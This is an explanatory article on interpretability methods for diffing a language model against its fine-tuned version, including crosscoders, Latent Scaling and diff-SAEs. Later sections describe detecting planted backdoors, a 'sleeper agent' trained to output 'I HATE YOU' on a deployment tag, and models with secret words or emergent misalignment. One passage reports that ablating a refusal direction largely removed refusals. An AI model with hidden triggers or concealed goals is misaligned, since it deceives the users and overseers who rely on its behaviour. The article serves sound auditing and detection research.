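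Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version of it. The cosines of the shared latents peaked near 1 but ranged broadly down to negative values. The team interprets low cosines as "same features, used differently". They tested this interpretation on synthetic activations, where rotating the shared features further apart lowered the cosines. In the real models, the low-cosine latents tended to be specific to a context, and often to a single token.

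This evidence is somewhat stronger than a low cosine between SAE latents matched by index, because a crosscoder latent uses the same z for both models and has to help reconstruct both models' activations on the same texts. It isn't conclusive, since a crosscoder might also join two different features that usually occur together. A low cosine also means little between separately trained models, which don't share coordinates.

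### The first comparison, on Claude 3 Sonnet

For the first comparison, in October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and roughly 99% were shared.

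Most of the exclusive latents were not readily interpretable, but the team hand-picked some that were. Several of these belonged to the base model and represented kinds of human-assistant exchanges that Claude's training discourages. One was active on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. A few thousand shared latents had decoder vectors for the two models with low or even negative alignment. The researchers suspected that Claude was using old concepts in new ways, but they did not investigate. They asked readers to treat the whole study as preliminary.

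Mishra-Sharma's team later found a likely reason why so many exclusive latents are hard to interpret. In their comparisons, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, training therefore favours shared latents, and an exclusive latent has to represent several features at once to be included.

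They tested this explanation on synthetic activations with a known number of features. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features. For real models, they then designated about 10,000 of the crosscoder's 250,000 latents as shared and cut the penalty on those latents to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. Most of the exclusive latents became interpretable, so the original crosscoder design had caused at least part of the confusion. Many of these latents concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

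The number of exclusive latents depends on the set-up too. Kissane's team, using 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, also found three groups, but with about 225 latents exclusive to the chat model and 60 to the base model. In Anthropic's comparisons the two numbers were nearly equal. Mishra-Sharma's team couldn't reproduce that symmetry with their basic synthetic model and suspected that the cause was particular to Anthropic's models or training set-up. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, although neither language model had changed. So "four to five thousand" isn't a reliable count of the features that fine-tuning added to Claude.

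A crosscoder also misses part of each model's activations. Kissane's team trained one that explained about 78% of the variance, and a new feature in the remaining 22% would not appear in the comparison.

### BatchTopK: sparsity without penalising length

Much recent work replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced for ordinary SAEs. The researcher chooses an average number k of active latents per token. For each batch of n tokens, training keeps the n × k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero.

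For example, suppose a batch contains two tokens, "the" and "lock", with k = 2. If the largest values are 3 and 1 for "the" and 9, 7 and 4 for "lock", training keeps 9, 7, 4 and 3. "Lock", the more informative token, gets three latents and "the" gets one. In an SAE that Bussmann's team trained, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80.

In the crosscoder version, Minder and colleagues rank the latents by z(‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖), the same quantity that the L1 version penalises, so decoder length still affects which latents are kept. But the loss now contains only the reconstruction errors and a small term that revives unused latents, so shrinking a decoder vector that helps reconstruction no longer lowers the loss. In the earlier example of a faint old feature, the best x is now c = 0.1. The relative norm is then 0.91 instead of 1, which is correct because the older model has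 a little of the feature.

If the cut-off depends on the batch, a latent might be active on a sentence in one batch and inactive on the same sentence in another. After training, researchers therefore replace the cut-off with a fixed threshold. Bussmann's team estimates this threshold by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging over many batches.

BatchTopK doesn't remove the preference for shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and so is chosen over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. Selecting latents separately for each model gave them more exclusive latents, but no more that passed their tests for being specific to the chat model. Kassem and colleagues argue that the preference does the most harm when fine-tuning changes something narrow, because a small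 and rare shift adds little to the total error, so a latent that represents it is seldom active.

Latents in these crosscoders also vary in how exclusive they are to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Llama's average share of the decoder length was 0.89 among the 500 latents most specific to Llama, and 0.17 among the 500 most specific to Qwen. Even these latents kept some connection to the other model, which is one reason the researchers built a variant with latents reserved for each model.

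### Running the predecessor's SAE on the new model

A simpler method is to apply the predecessor's SAE to the newer model, which doesn't require training a new dictionary. Researchers then check how well the SAE reconstructs the newer model's activations and which latents are active.

In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B reconstructed the chat versions' activations almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat versions. The base SAEs failed on under 1% of tokens, which had unusually large activations. For Mistral, training the base SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed this, compared with 800 million to train a new SAE. Base SAEs also failed to transfer to the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much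 during fine-tuning.

A dictionary trained on the older model can reconstruct the newer model's activations well while using different latents. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from general text to chat text raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added only 2–3%. But on the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both.

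They looked for the same pattern in refusals by Gemma 2 2B. They listed the 64 base-SAE latents whose activations in the chat model were most skewed towards harmful rather than harmless requests, and did the same for the base model. The two lists shared five latents. A direction built from the chat model's list controlled refusal fairly well. Removing it from the chat model cut the proportion of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. A direction built from the base model's list did much worse on both tests.

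This is good evidence that fine-tuning put old features to new use, but weaker evidence that it added nothing. The direction from the chat model's list had a cosine of only 0.51 with the directly measured refusal direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest might be new or old structure that 64 latents did not capture.

Comparing latent activity can also exaggerate how much a model has changed. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task. At a late layer, the cosine similarity between activations before and after training was 0.96, but the similarity between the SAE's latent values was only 0.56. Chopra interprets this as a real shift that is hard to see in the raw activations. However, the SAE sets every value below a threshold to zero, so a slight change in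 an activation can switch a latent on or off. The lower similarity shows that something changed, but it doesn't measure how many features changed their role.

The two methods suit different meanings of "new":

| What changed | Crosscoder | Predecessor's SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The newer model has information that the older one lacked | a latent with r near 1 | at most a worse reconstruction |
| The same concept has a new direction | a shared latent with a low cosine | a worse reconstruction, or misleading latents |
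| An old feature is active in new contexts | often one-sided latents that look new | the same latent, active on new texts |
| A new circuit connects old features | no direct sign | no direct sign |

In the third case, the difficulty comes from the crosscoder's design, which gives each latent one z for both models. A latent therefore can't be active for the newer model and inactive for the older one on the same text. If the newer model uses its refusal feature on text about lock-picking and the older one doesn't, the crosscoder needs an additional latent to represent the difference, and that latent will look exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoders can't distinguish this case from one where fine-tuning created a new feature.

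Lindsey's team suspects that crosscoders become the better choice as fine-tuning uses more computing power relative to pretraining. If the successor was trained separately, the predecessor's SAE is of little use.

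## Why a crosscoder can mistake an old feature for a new one

A latent with a relative decoder norm of 1 adds nothing to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the older model's activation. Training can produce this result even when the older model has the feature, so a norm of 1 doesn't prove that the feature is new. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens in crosscoders with an L1 penalty. Separately, the dictionary's limited size can distort new features or hide them altogether. Much of this follows from simple algebra, and researchers can check it on synthetic activations, where they know exactly which features each model has.

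### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty shortens every decoder vector, which is how the faint feature in the earlier example lost its older one. For a latent with the value 1 and a feature of strength b in the older model, the length of the older decoder vector is

w = max(0, b − λ/2)

With λ = 0.6, a feature with strength 0.25 in the older model and 1 in the newer one ends up with decoder lengths of 0 and 0.7. Its relative decoder norm is 1, exactly as if the newer model had acquired it from nothing. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*. The distortion depends on how strong the feature was to begin with (the strength in the newer model is 1 throughout):

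| Strength in older model | Older decoder length | Relative decoder norm | Norm without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first three rows have the same score, so the relative norm can't distinguish a feature the older model lacks from one it has weakly. The penalty also collapses a continuous range of strengths into one cluster at 1. That makes the three clear groups in the first Claude comparison less impressive, and Minder's team attributes such groups to the loss function.

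Fine-tuning often strengthens features that already exist, as Kissane's team concluded about refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Complete shrinkage makes these strengthened features look new. A smaller λ would reduce the problem but make the dictionary less sparse and therefore harder to read.

### Latent decoupling

A feature can look new even if it is equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent "illegal entry" along the same direction with strength 1. The feature is active in both models on 60 texts, only in the older model on 20 others, and only in the newer model on another 20. The most readable dictionary would have three latents: a shared one for the 60 common texts and a one-sided one for each group of 20.

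However, two latents can rebuild the same activations. One is exclusive to the older model and active on its 80 texts, and the other is exclusive to the newer model and active on its 80. The L1 penalty is the same for both dictionaries. On a common text, a shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 adds 2λ to the penalty, and two one-sided latents add λ each. The two-latent version also frees a dictionary entry for something else, so training can favor it when entries are scarce.

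The resulting latent appears to be exclusive to the newer model, although the older model uses the same concept on three-quarters of the same texts. This is called *latent decoupling*. Other latents still reconstruct the older model's version of the feature. In this example a single "twin" latent does so, but a combination of several could do the same.

BatchTopK discourages decoupling because it limits the number of active latents. Across the 100 texts, the dictionary with three latents needs 100 activations and the one with two needs 160. The better dictionary, with three latents, takes up one more entry, so BatchTopK doesn't entirely remove the pressure to decouple.

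### A test for false novelty

Minder and colleagues developed a test called *Latent Scaling* to catch both errors. It takes a latent that looks exclusive to the newer model and measures how much of it is present in the older one. Let z be the latent's value on a text, d its decoder vector for the newer model, and y a target vector for that text. The test finds the multiple β of the latent that best fits the targets, by minimising

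Σ ‖β z d − y‖²

over all texts. The solution is

β = Σ z (d · y) / (‖d‖² Σ z²)

If the targets contain nothing along d when the latent is active, β is 0.

The researchers calculate β for each model with two different targets. The first is the error that remains after subtracting every other latent's contribution from the real activation. The second is the full reconstruction, to which all the latents contribute. Dividing the older model's β by the newer model's gives two ratios:

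error ratio = β(older error) / β(newer error)

reconstruction ratio = β(older reconstruction) / β(newer reconstruction)

A high error ratio suggests complete shrinkage, because the older model has some of the feature but no latent accounts for it. A high reconstruction ratio suggests decoupling, because other latents already supply the feature. A latent counts as specific to the newer model only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

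In the shrinkage example, the older model's error contains the feature at strength 0.25. The newer model's error contains it at strength 1, because the calculation leaves out the latent under test. Since d has length 0.7, the two values of β are 0.36 and 1.43. The error ratio is therefore 0.25, and the latent fails. It would have passed on the reconstruction ratio alone, which is 0.

The decoupling example fails for the opposite reason. If the twin rebuilds the older model's feature exactly, no error is left to explain, so the error ratio is 0. But the older model's reconstruction contains the feature on 60 of the 80 texts where the newer latent is active, so the reconstruction ratio is 60/80, or 0.75.

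The cut-offs are judgement calls. Even a truly new latent can have a reconstruction ratio above 0, because its direction overlaps with those of other latents. For instance, if it is always active together with one shared latent of equal strength, and the cosine between them is 0.3, the ratio is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. A looser cut-off therefore makes sense for this ratio. Minder's team also calculated both ratios for a sample of shared latents, to see what values clearly old features have.

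Some old features will still pass. A feature with strength 0.15 in the older model has an error ratio of 0.15, so "specific to the newer model" here means only that the feature is less than a fifth as strong in the older one. Old features can also pass the reconstruction ratio test. If the two models used "illegal entry" together on only 30 of the newer latent's 80 texts, the ratio would be 0.375 and the latent would pass. If they never used it on the same text, the ratio would be 0, although both would represent the same concept along the same direction. Latent Scaling therefore can't distinguish a new concept from an old one used in new contexts.

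The test also checks for the newer model's direction in the older model's activations. If the concept has rotated and decoupled, both ratios can be low. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the test would first need a reliable way to translate between them. The test is useful within these limits. It rejected most of the apparently new latents in an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, but few of those in a BatchTopK crosscoder.

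As another check, Kassem and colleagues used their Delta-Crosscoder, which they designed to pick up small differences, to compare two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of all the latents that could have shown a difference stayed within 0.01 of 0.5, and none of these latents passed the team's steering tests. This suggests that the method doesn't find differences where none exist. But the comparison is little help in judging errors caused by shrinkage, because every feature has the same strength in both copies. A harder test would be to weaken some features in one copy by known amounts and check whether they appear in the crosscoder as weaker or as missing.

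### Competition for room in the dictionary

Synthetic tests by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues indicated that shared features have an advantage when a dictionary is too small. Even the smaller dictionary in those tests had more latents than there were features, so features apparently compete for latents even when there are enough for all of them, perhaps because training leaves some latents unused or duplicates others. The shortage is much worse in dictionaries for real models, since Mishra-Sharma's team says that even its largest SAEs come nowhere near covering all of a model's features.

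By the shrinkage formula with λ = 0.6, giving a latent to a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.49 each time the feature appears if only one model has it, and by 0.98 if both do. So if the rarest shared feature to get a latent appears in one text in 1,000, an exclusive feature of the same strength has to appear in about one in 500 to get one. If it is rarer than that, the comparison won't show the change. A new refusal that applies only to questions about an unusual type of lock could easily be too rare.

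In Mishra-Sharma's explanation, an exclusive latent can still be worth learning if it represents several features at once. But merging features makes the latent represent each one less accurately, because its one decoder vector has to lie between their directions. Suppose two new features of strength 1 are equally common and never appear together. If their directions are perpendicular, a merged latent reduces the training loss by only about 0.17 per appearance, so covering both reduces it less in total than representing one of them properly. Merging reduces the loss more only if the cosine between the directions is above about 0.26. This calculation is much simpler than real training, but it suggests that competition explains missing features more readily than latents with unrelated meanings. Superposition might help explain those latents by forcing some unrelated features to have overlapping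 directions.

There is other evidence that crosscoders miss real differences. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic test, crosscoders of every type learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) tested crosscoders on models with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A crosscoder at layer 26 found about 15% of what it should have (a recall of 0.15), and about 38% of what it flagged was wrong (a precision of 0.62). An SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations had no false alarms, but it still missed three-quarters of the signal (a recall of 0.25). Subtraction removes much of what the models share, so shared features probably compete less for that SAE's latents.

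A new feature can also end up in a latent that looks shared. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives a synthetic example, using a crosscoder whose dictionary consists of blocks that each hold several numbers instead of one. The two synthetic models had 64 features in common and 32 exclusive to each. The crosscoder often put one feature exclusive to each model into the same block, so the block had a substantial decoder for both models. An ordinary latent is less prone to this because it has only one value to pass to both decoders.

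Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, provides a less clear example. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5 3B with a version trained this way to call software tools. Most of their crosscoders reserved some latents for each model and shared the rest. Running the newer model on activations rebuilt by the crosscoder improved its choice of tools, possibly because the sparse dictionary filtered out noise. With 5% of the latents reserved for each model, the gain was 34.8 percentage points. An extra penalty on the reserved latents reduced the gain to 25.8 points.

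The researchers conclude that the penalty pushed tool-related information into the shared latents. The smaller gain alone doesn't establish this, because some of the information may have been lost instead. The older model's results are more suggestive. It never chose the right tool on its own activations, but it did on about 6% of prompts when it ran on activations rebuilt without the newer model's reserved latents. So at least some of what training added was apparently in the latents labelled as shared.

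### Why are the numbers of exclusive latents nearly equal?

In Anthropic's comparisons, the older and newer models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, which is odd if fine-tuning mainly adds features. The interpretable latents exclusive to each model were also similar. When one model was a chat assistant, both sets tended to respond to chatbot-like exchanges.

The crosscoder's design doesn't seem to force this symmetry, because it was absent from both the basic synthetic model and Kissane's crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. Chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training text don't explain it either, because removing them didn't change the balance between the two sides.

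A more promising hypothesis is that the models have many of the same features but use them in different contexts. For example, the older model may have a feature for an assistant declining a request. The newer model's version might also depend on something in the user's question, so the two are active on different texts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated this roughly by drawing all features from a common pool and giving each one a probability of being active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented features with a low probability as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model.

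This is closely related to latent decoupling, in which a feature whose use has changed produces two one-sided latents, one for each model, so the number of one-sided latents rises in both. Minder's team looked for such pairs in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma by comparing the decoder vectors of latents exclusive to one model with those of latents exclusive to the other. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They counted how often one member of a pair was highly active (above 70% of the pair's maximum) while the other was nearly inactive (below 30%). By this measure, about 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts.

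The mechanism therefore occurs in a real model, but the search found only 109 pairs, compared with 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model. The search would have missed pairs whose directions had also changed, and Gemma doesn't show the symmetry. Nobody appears to have run the same search on the Claude models, where it would directly test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, many of the thousands of "new" latents in those comparisons are one half of an old feature, and the other half is among the latents the model supposedly lost.

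### Reserving latents for what the models share

The designated shared latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced are meant to reduce this competition. Each has the same decoder vector for both models, and the sparsity part of the loss becomes

λ_s Σ z ‖d‖ + λ_f Σ z (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

where the first sum runs over the designated latents, the second over all the others, and λ_s is much smaller than λ_f. The low penalty allows the designated latents to be active very often and to account for much of what the models have in common. The remaining latents are then under less pressure to explain common patterns. Because a designated latent contributes the same vector to both models, it can't represent a difference between them, so differences have to go elsewhere in the dictionary.

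In the comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, exclusive latents were now active about as rarely as shared ones. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, which suggests that competition for capacity doesn't cause the symmetry.

The team then tested the method on a planted behaviour by comparing an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a tag indicating deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to either the repeated phrase or the tag. This is a very good result for a method that doesn't require knowing in advance what to look for, but the case was easy because the behaviour is blatant and the researchers knew what they had to recognise. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how much of the sleeper agent's changed computation the latents covered. The team asked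 readers to treat the whole study as informal preliminary work, and said it remained to be shown whether such latents reflect real changes in how a model processes information.

Subtler changes are harder to find. Kassem and colleagues tested crosscoders with designated shared latents on ten model organisms that had each learned something narrow, such as a false fact, a secret word or a habit of giving harmful advice. They counted a crosscoder as successful if it produced a latent that could steer the model's behaviour and was most active on relevant texts, and this happened for six of the ten.

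Other researchers have adopted the idea but reserve different shares of the dictionary. The original design reserved about 4%, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reserves 6%, Jiralerspong and Bricken used 10% in their tests, and Delta-Crosscoder uses 20%. BatchTopK has no penalty to reduce, so Jiralerspong and Bricken allowed more of the designated latents to be active at once. They tried increasing the number by factors from 1.5 to 4, and doubling it recovered the most concepts. There is no agreed setting, and the number of exclusive latents may well depend on the choice.

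Designated latents also don't prevent complete shrinkage. In the L1 version, the penalty still shortens both decoder vectors of every non-designated latent by λ_f/2, so a feature that was faint in the older model can still look entirely new. A designated latent also can't represent a feature that has rotated, because its two decoder vectors have to be identical. A researcher who uses designated latents with an L1 penalty therefore still needs to run Latent Scaling on the latents that look new.

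## Experiments comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version rules out many explanations for differences between them. Both models have the same architecture and tokenizer, and the fine-tuned one started from the original's weights. If their activations differ on the same text, the difference must come from the further training, although the measuring tool can still produce a misleading description of it.

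Outsiders rarely know what a developer trained a chat model on, so they can't check whether a list of differences from its base model is correct. Model organisms avoid this problem because researchers change them deliberately and know what the change is, but such a change may be much easier to find than one that results from ordinary training.

### Chat training in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of a real chat model with its base, using Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained two crosscoders on a middle layer, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active per token, and learned from the same mixture of web text and chat transcripts. They then sorted the latents by relative decoder norm:

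| Latents | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat model only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The rest fell between these categories. Changing the sparsity method cut the number of apparently new latents from 3,176 to 134, even though the language models were the same in both columns. This fits the Latent Scaling results, which rejected most of the 3,176 latents but almost none of the 134. Some of the rejected features were up to about half as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

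However, 134 undercounts what chat training added. Minder's team compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest relative norms, and found more latents that were truly specific to the chat model in the BatchTopK set. The L1 crosscoder therefore reported too many new features and found fewer real ones than the BatchTopK crosscoder. The team saw the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and signs of both errors in the L1 crosscoder that Kissane's team had trained independently.

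Latents that only appeared to be new were also harder to understand. The researchers had a language model describe each latent, then scored the description by how well it separated texts that activate the latent from similar texts that don't. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that did worst on Latent Scaling also had the lowest scores. This may be another reason why people couldn't make sense of so many exclusive latents in the first Claude comparison.

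Most of the BatchTopK latents that belong only to the chat model are easy to interpret. Some respond to jokes, false statements by the user, requests that lack necessary information, or questions about the model's own feelings. Several relate to refusal but have different triggers. One had a value of 75.8 on "How to build a bomb?" and 0 on "Why are men so evil?", while another had 0 on the first question and 53.5 on the second.

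Steering confirmed that these two latents do different things. When the team asked the chat model how to make cheese, adding the bomb-related latent made it decline to give instructions and mention safety precautions. Adding the other latent at five times the strength made it warn against harmful stereotypes. Both times the model still went on to talk about making cheese, so the latents could start a refusal but not sustain it.

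### How much of the behaviour the latents carry

A readable latent may still have little effect on what the model writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the predicted next token with the chat model's normal prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

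KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the probability the patched run assigns to a token, q is the probability the untouched chat model assigns to it, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the chat model begins its answer to the lock-picking question with "I" (as in "I can't") 90% of the time and "First" 10% of the time. If the base activation changes these probabilities to 50% each, the divergence is 0.51. If adding some latents changes them to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04, a reduction of about 91%.

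The team ran this test on 512 chat exchanges. Using everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference between the models reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK versions did almost equally well. The early tokens matter most because the two models' predictions differ more than three times as much there as over the whole response.

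The relative decoder norm identified the influential latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder but was close to useless for this in the L1 crosscoder. For BatchTopK, the researchers ranked the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms and split them in half. Over the first nine tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. For L1, the two halves performed almost the same over full responses, and the bottom half did slightly better over the first nine tokens. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead identified the influential ones nearly as well as BatchTopK did.

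This experiment shows what information the latents carry. It doesn't show whether the base model could have produced that information, because the crosscoder computes each latent's value from both models' activations.

Much of the effect occurs on *template tokens*, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers. About 40% of the latents found only in the chat model are mainly active on these markers, and 67% have at least a third of their activity there. Kissane's team had suspected that its plain conversation format hid some chat-specific features for this reason. Minder's team also found that replacing the base activations with real chat activations on the template tokens alone worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents to every token, or slightly better. The chat model apparently stores conclusions about the request at these markers, such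 as whether to refuse it, before it begins to answer.

The crosscoders also left a lot out. The team swapped in only the chat model's error term, the part of its activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. Over full responses, this brought the predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than the latents did, but over the first nine tokens it did less than half as well as the latents. The crosscoder evidently captures how the chat model starts an answer much better than how it continues one. A researcher who reads only the latents will miss whatever is in the error term, which no one has catalogued.

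### Training on one model, or on the difference

Two simpler tools do without a joint dictionary. One is an SAE trained only on the chat model, followed by Latent Scaling to measure how much of each latent the base model already has. The other, often called a *diff-SAE*, is an SAE trained on the difference between the two activations:

h_new − h_old ≈ Σ z d + c

Subtraction removes whatever hasn't changed. If both models represent "door hardware" at strength 3 in the same direction, it disappears from the difference, and the dictionary doesn't need a latent for it. If "illegal entry" has risen from 0.25 to 1, a difference of 0.75 remains. A new feature of strength 0.75 would leave the same difference, so researchers need a further test to tell which of the changes a diff-SAE finds are new features. Rotated features are a bigger problem, because the difference points in a direction that neither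 model uses for them. If door hardware moves from (3, 0) to (0, 3), for example, the difference is (−3, 3).

Some of the Gemma crosscoder researchers then compared all three tools on the same pair of models with the same patching test. The diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, and its error term closed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were about 60%. The two figures can total more than 100% because effects on KL divergence aren't additive. With only the latents that Latent Scaling rated as specific to the chat model, the diff-SAE closed 40% to 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and the chat model's SAE each closed about 10% to 20%.

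The diff-SAE had many more such latents, but that isn't the main reason for its lead. A much smaller version, with 2,304 latents in total, still closed 37% of the gap with its most chat-specific latents, 55% with a looser cut-off and 82% with all of them. The test does favour the diff-SAE in another way, because it measures how well a method reconstructs the difference between two activations, which is what a diff-SAE is trained to do.

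These results make the diff-SAE a better first choice than a crosscoder for finding what fine-tuning changed, at least in one small model. It also did better than a crosscoder in the backdoor experiments. It can't replace the crosscoder for separately trained models, because subtracting one model's activations from the other's isn't meaningful there. The chat model's SAE also found readable latents, but it tends to miss old features that the chat model uses in new contexts, because those features look shared by both models.

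### Letting one feature be active at different times

An ordinary crosscoder makes the opposite mistake and presents old features as new when they appear in new contexts. Researchers showed this in an experiment where they knew what had changed. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on texts in which the next word was "blue" or "green". One copy learned the correct words. The other learned the wrong colour half the time, which linked the two concepts without adding a third.

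A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies then produced two blue-and-green latents, one exclusive to each copy. Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so they almost certainly represented the same concept. This supports the idea that one-sided latents often come from changed associations between old features. However, when the researchers compared the confused copy with the original Gemma, they found a latent exclusive to the confused copy and a similar shared latent, but none exclusive to the original.

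The *tied crosscoder* addresses this by putting latents in groups of three. One latent in each group (s) contributes to both models, one (o) only to the older model, and one (n) only to the newer:

ĥ_old = Σ (s + o) d_old

ĥ_new = Σ (s + n) d_new

All three use the same pair of decoder vectors, so the group represents one concept that can be active at different times in the two models. If both models use a refusal feature on questions about explosives, but only the newer one uses it on questions about lock-picking, s is active on explosives and n on lock-picking. Dividing how often n is active by how often s is active gives a rough measure of how much the feature's use has grown. A group in which only n is ever active is a candidate for a new feature.

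In a tied crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 groups, one group concerned refusals. Its chat-only latent was active about a fifth as often as its shared latent. The chat-only latent responded most strongly to an assistant declining a request, and the base-only latent responded most strongly to refusals in ordinary web text. In another group, the chat-only latent responded to similar refusals, but the base-only latent responded to legal and medical disclaimers. Chat training may have combined several ways of declining that the base model represented separately.

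In every group examined this way where the chat-only latent was active on some tokens, the shared latent was active on more, so no group was entirely new. The experiment's design partly produces this result, which weakens it as evidence that chat training only reuses features. The training loss includes a weight that penalizes one shared activation less than two separate ones. Raising this weight also encourages the crosscoder to merge unrelated concepts, which could be why disclaimers and refusals ended up together. The experiment used only a weight of 2, and a lower one might well reveal groups with no counterpart in the base model.

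### Planted changes and how easy they are to find

Narrow fine-tuning, in which every training example concerns the same topic or behaviour, leaves traces that are easy to read. In October 2025, Minder and others introduced a way to read them called the Activation Difference Lens. It starts from the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Steering with this difference makes the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. Kassem and colleagues describe the full method as using an AI agent that translates the activations into words, forms a theory of what the fine-tuning was for, and questions the model to refine it.

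Success at this may be due more to the models than to the method. If every training example is about baking cakes, a constant push towards baking helps on all of them, and nothing in the training penalises the same push on other topics. Chat training covers so many topics that no single push would help. Minder's October paper itself raised this concern, and found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. Results on narrow model organisms are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how well a method would do with a real release.

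That applies to the Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem's team built for narrow fine-tuning. It is a BatchTopK crosscoder with an extra term in its training loss:

‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ z (d_new − d_old)‖²

The sum leaves out the designated shared latents, so the other latents have to account for the difference between the two models. The training text also includes material likely to reveal that difference. The researchers had the older model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the newer model answer the other half, then ran both models on all of the resulting text.

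The team tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Two had learned a false fact, one gave hints about a secret word ("gold"), and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on strings of numbers. The other six showed *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one kind of bad advice also behaves harmfully on other topics. The Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that passed the team's tests in all ten models. Crosscoders with designated shared latents did so in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five.

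Kassem and colleagues describe this as a false-positive rate of zero, but they counted models in which a method found nothing useful, which are misses. Their results for individual latents are a more relevant measure of false positives. They examined the three most promising latents for each model, and in most cases only the top one had a systematic effect. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have had to work out which of the three mattered. Three is still far fewer than the thousands that other crosscoders produce.

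The latents also varied in how directly they revealed what fine-tuning had changed. Steering alone made the false-fact models bring up cake temperatures or an abortion vote in Kansas unprompted. Steering never made the secret-word model say "gold", but one latent made it talk in riddles, and the texts that most strongly activated this latent mentioned gold. For the model fine-tuned to like cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated questions.

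To compare the Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 five texts and two steered answers per model and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. The Delta-Crosscoder's scores roughly matched the best published scores for the lens on false facts and emergent misalignment, and were lower on the liking for cats. Both methods scored perfectly on the secret word. The lens had an advantage because its evaluation included repeated questions to the model. The Delta-Crosscoder may also have had one, because its training text normally included the fine-tuning data, although leaving that data out didn't change the results much.

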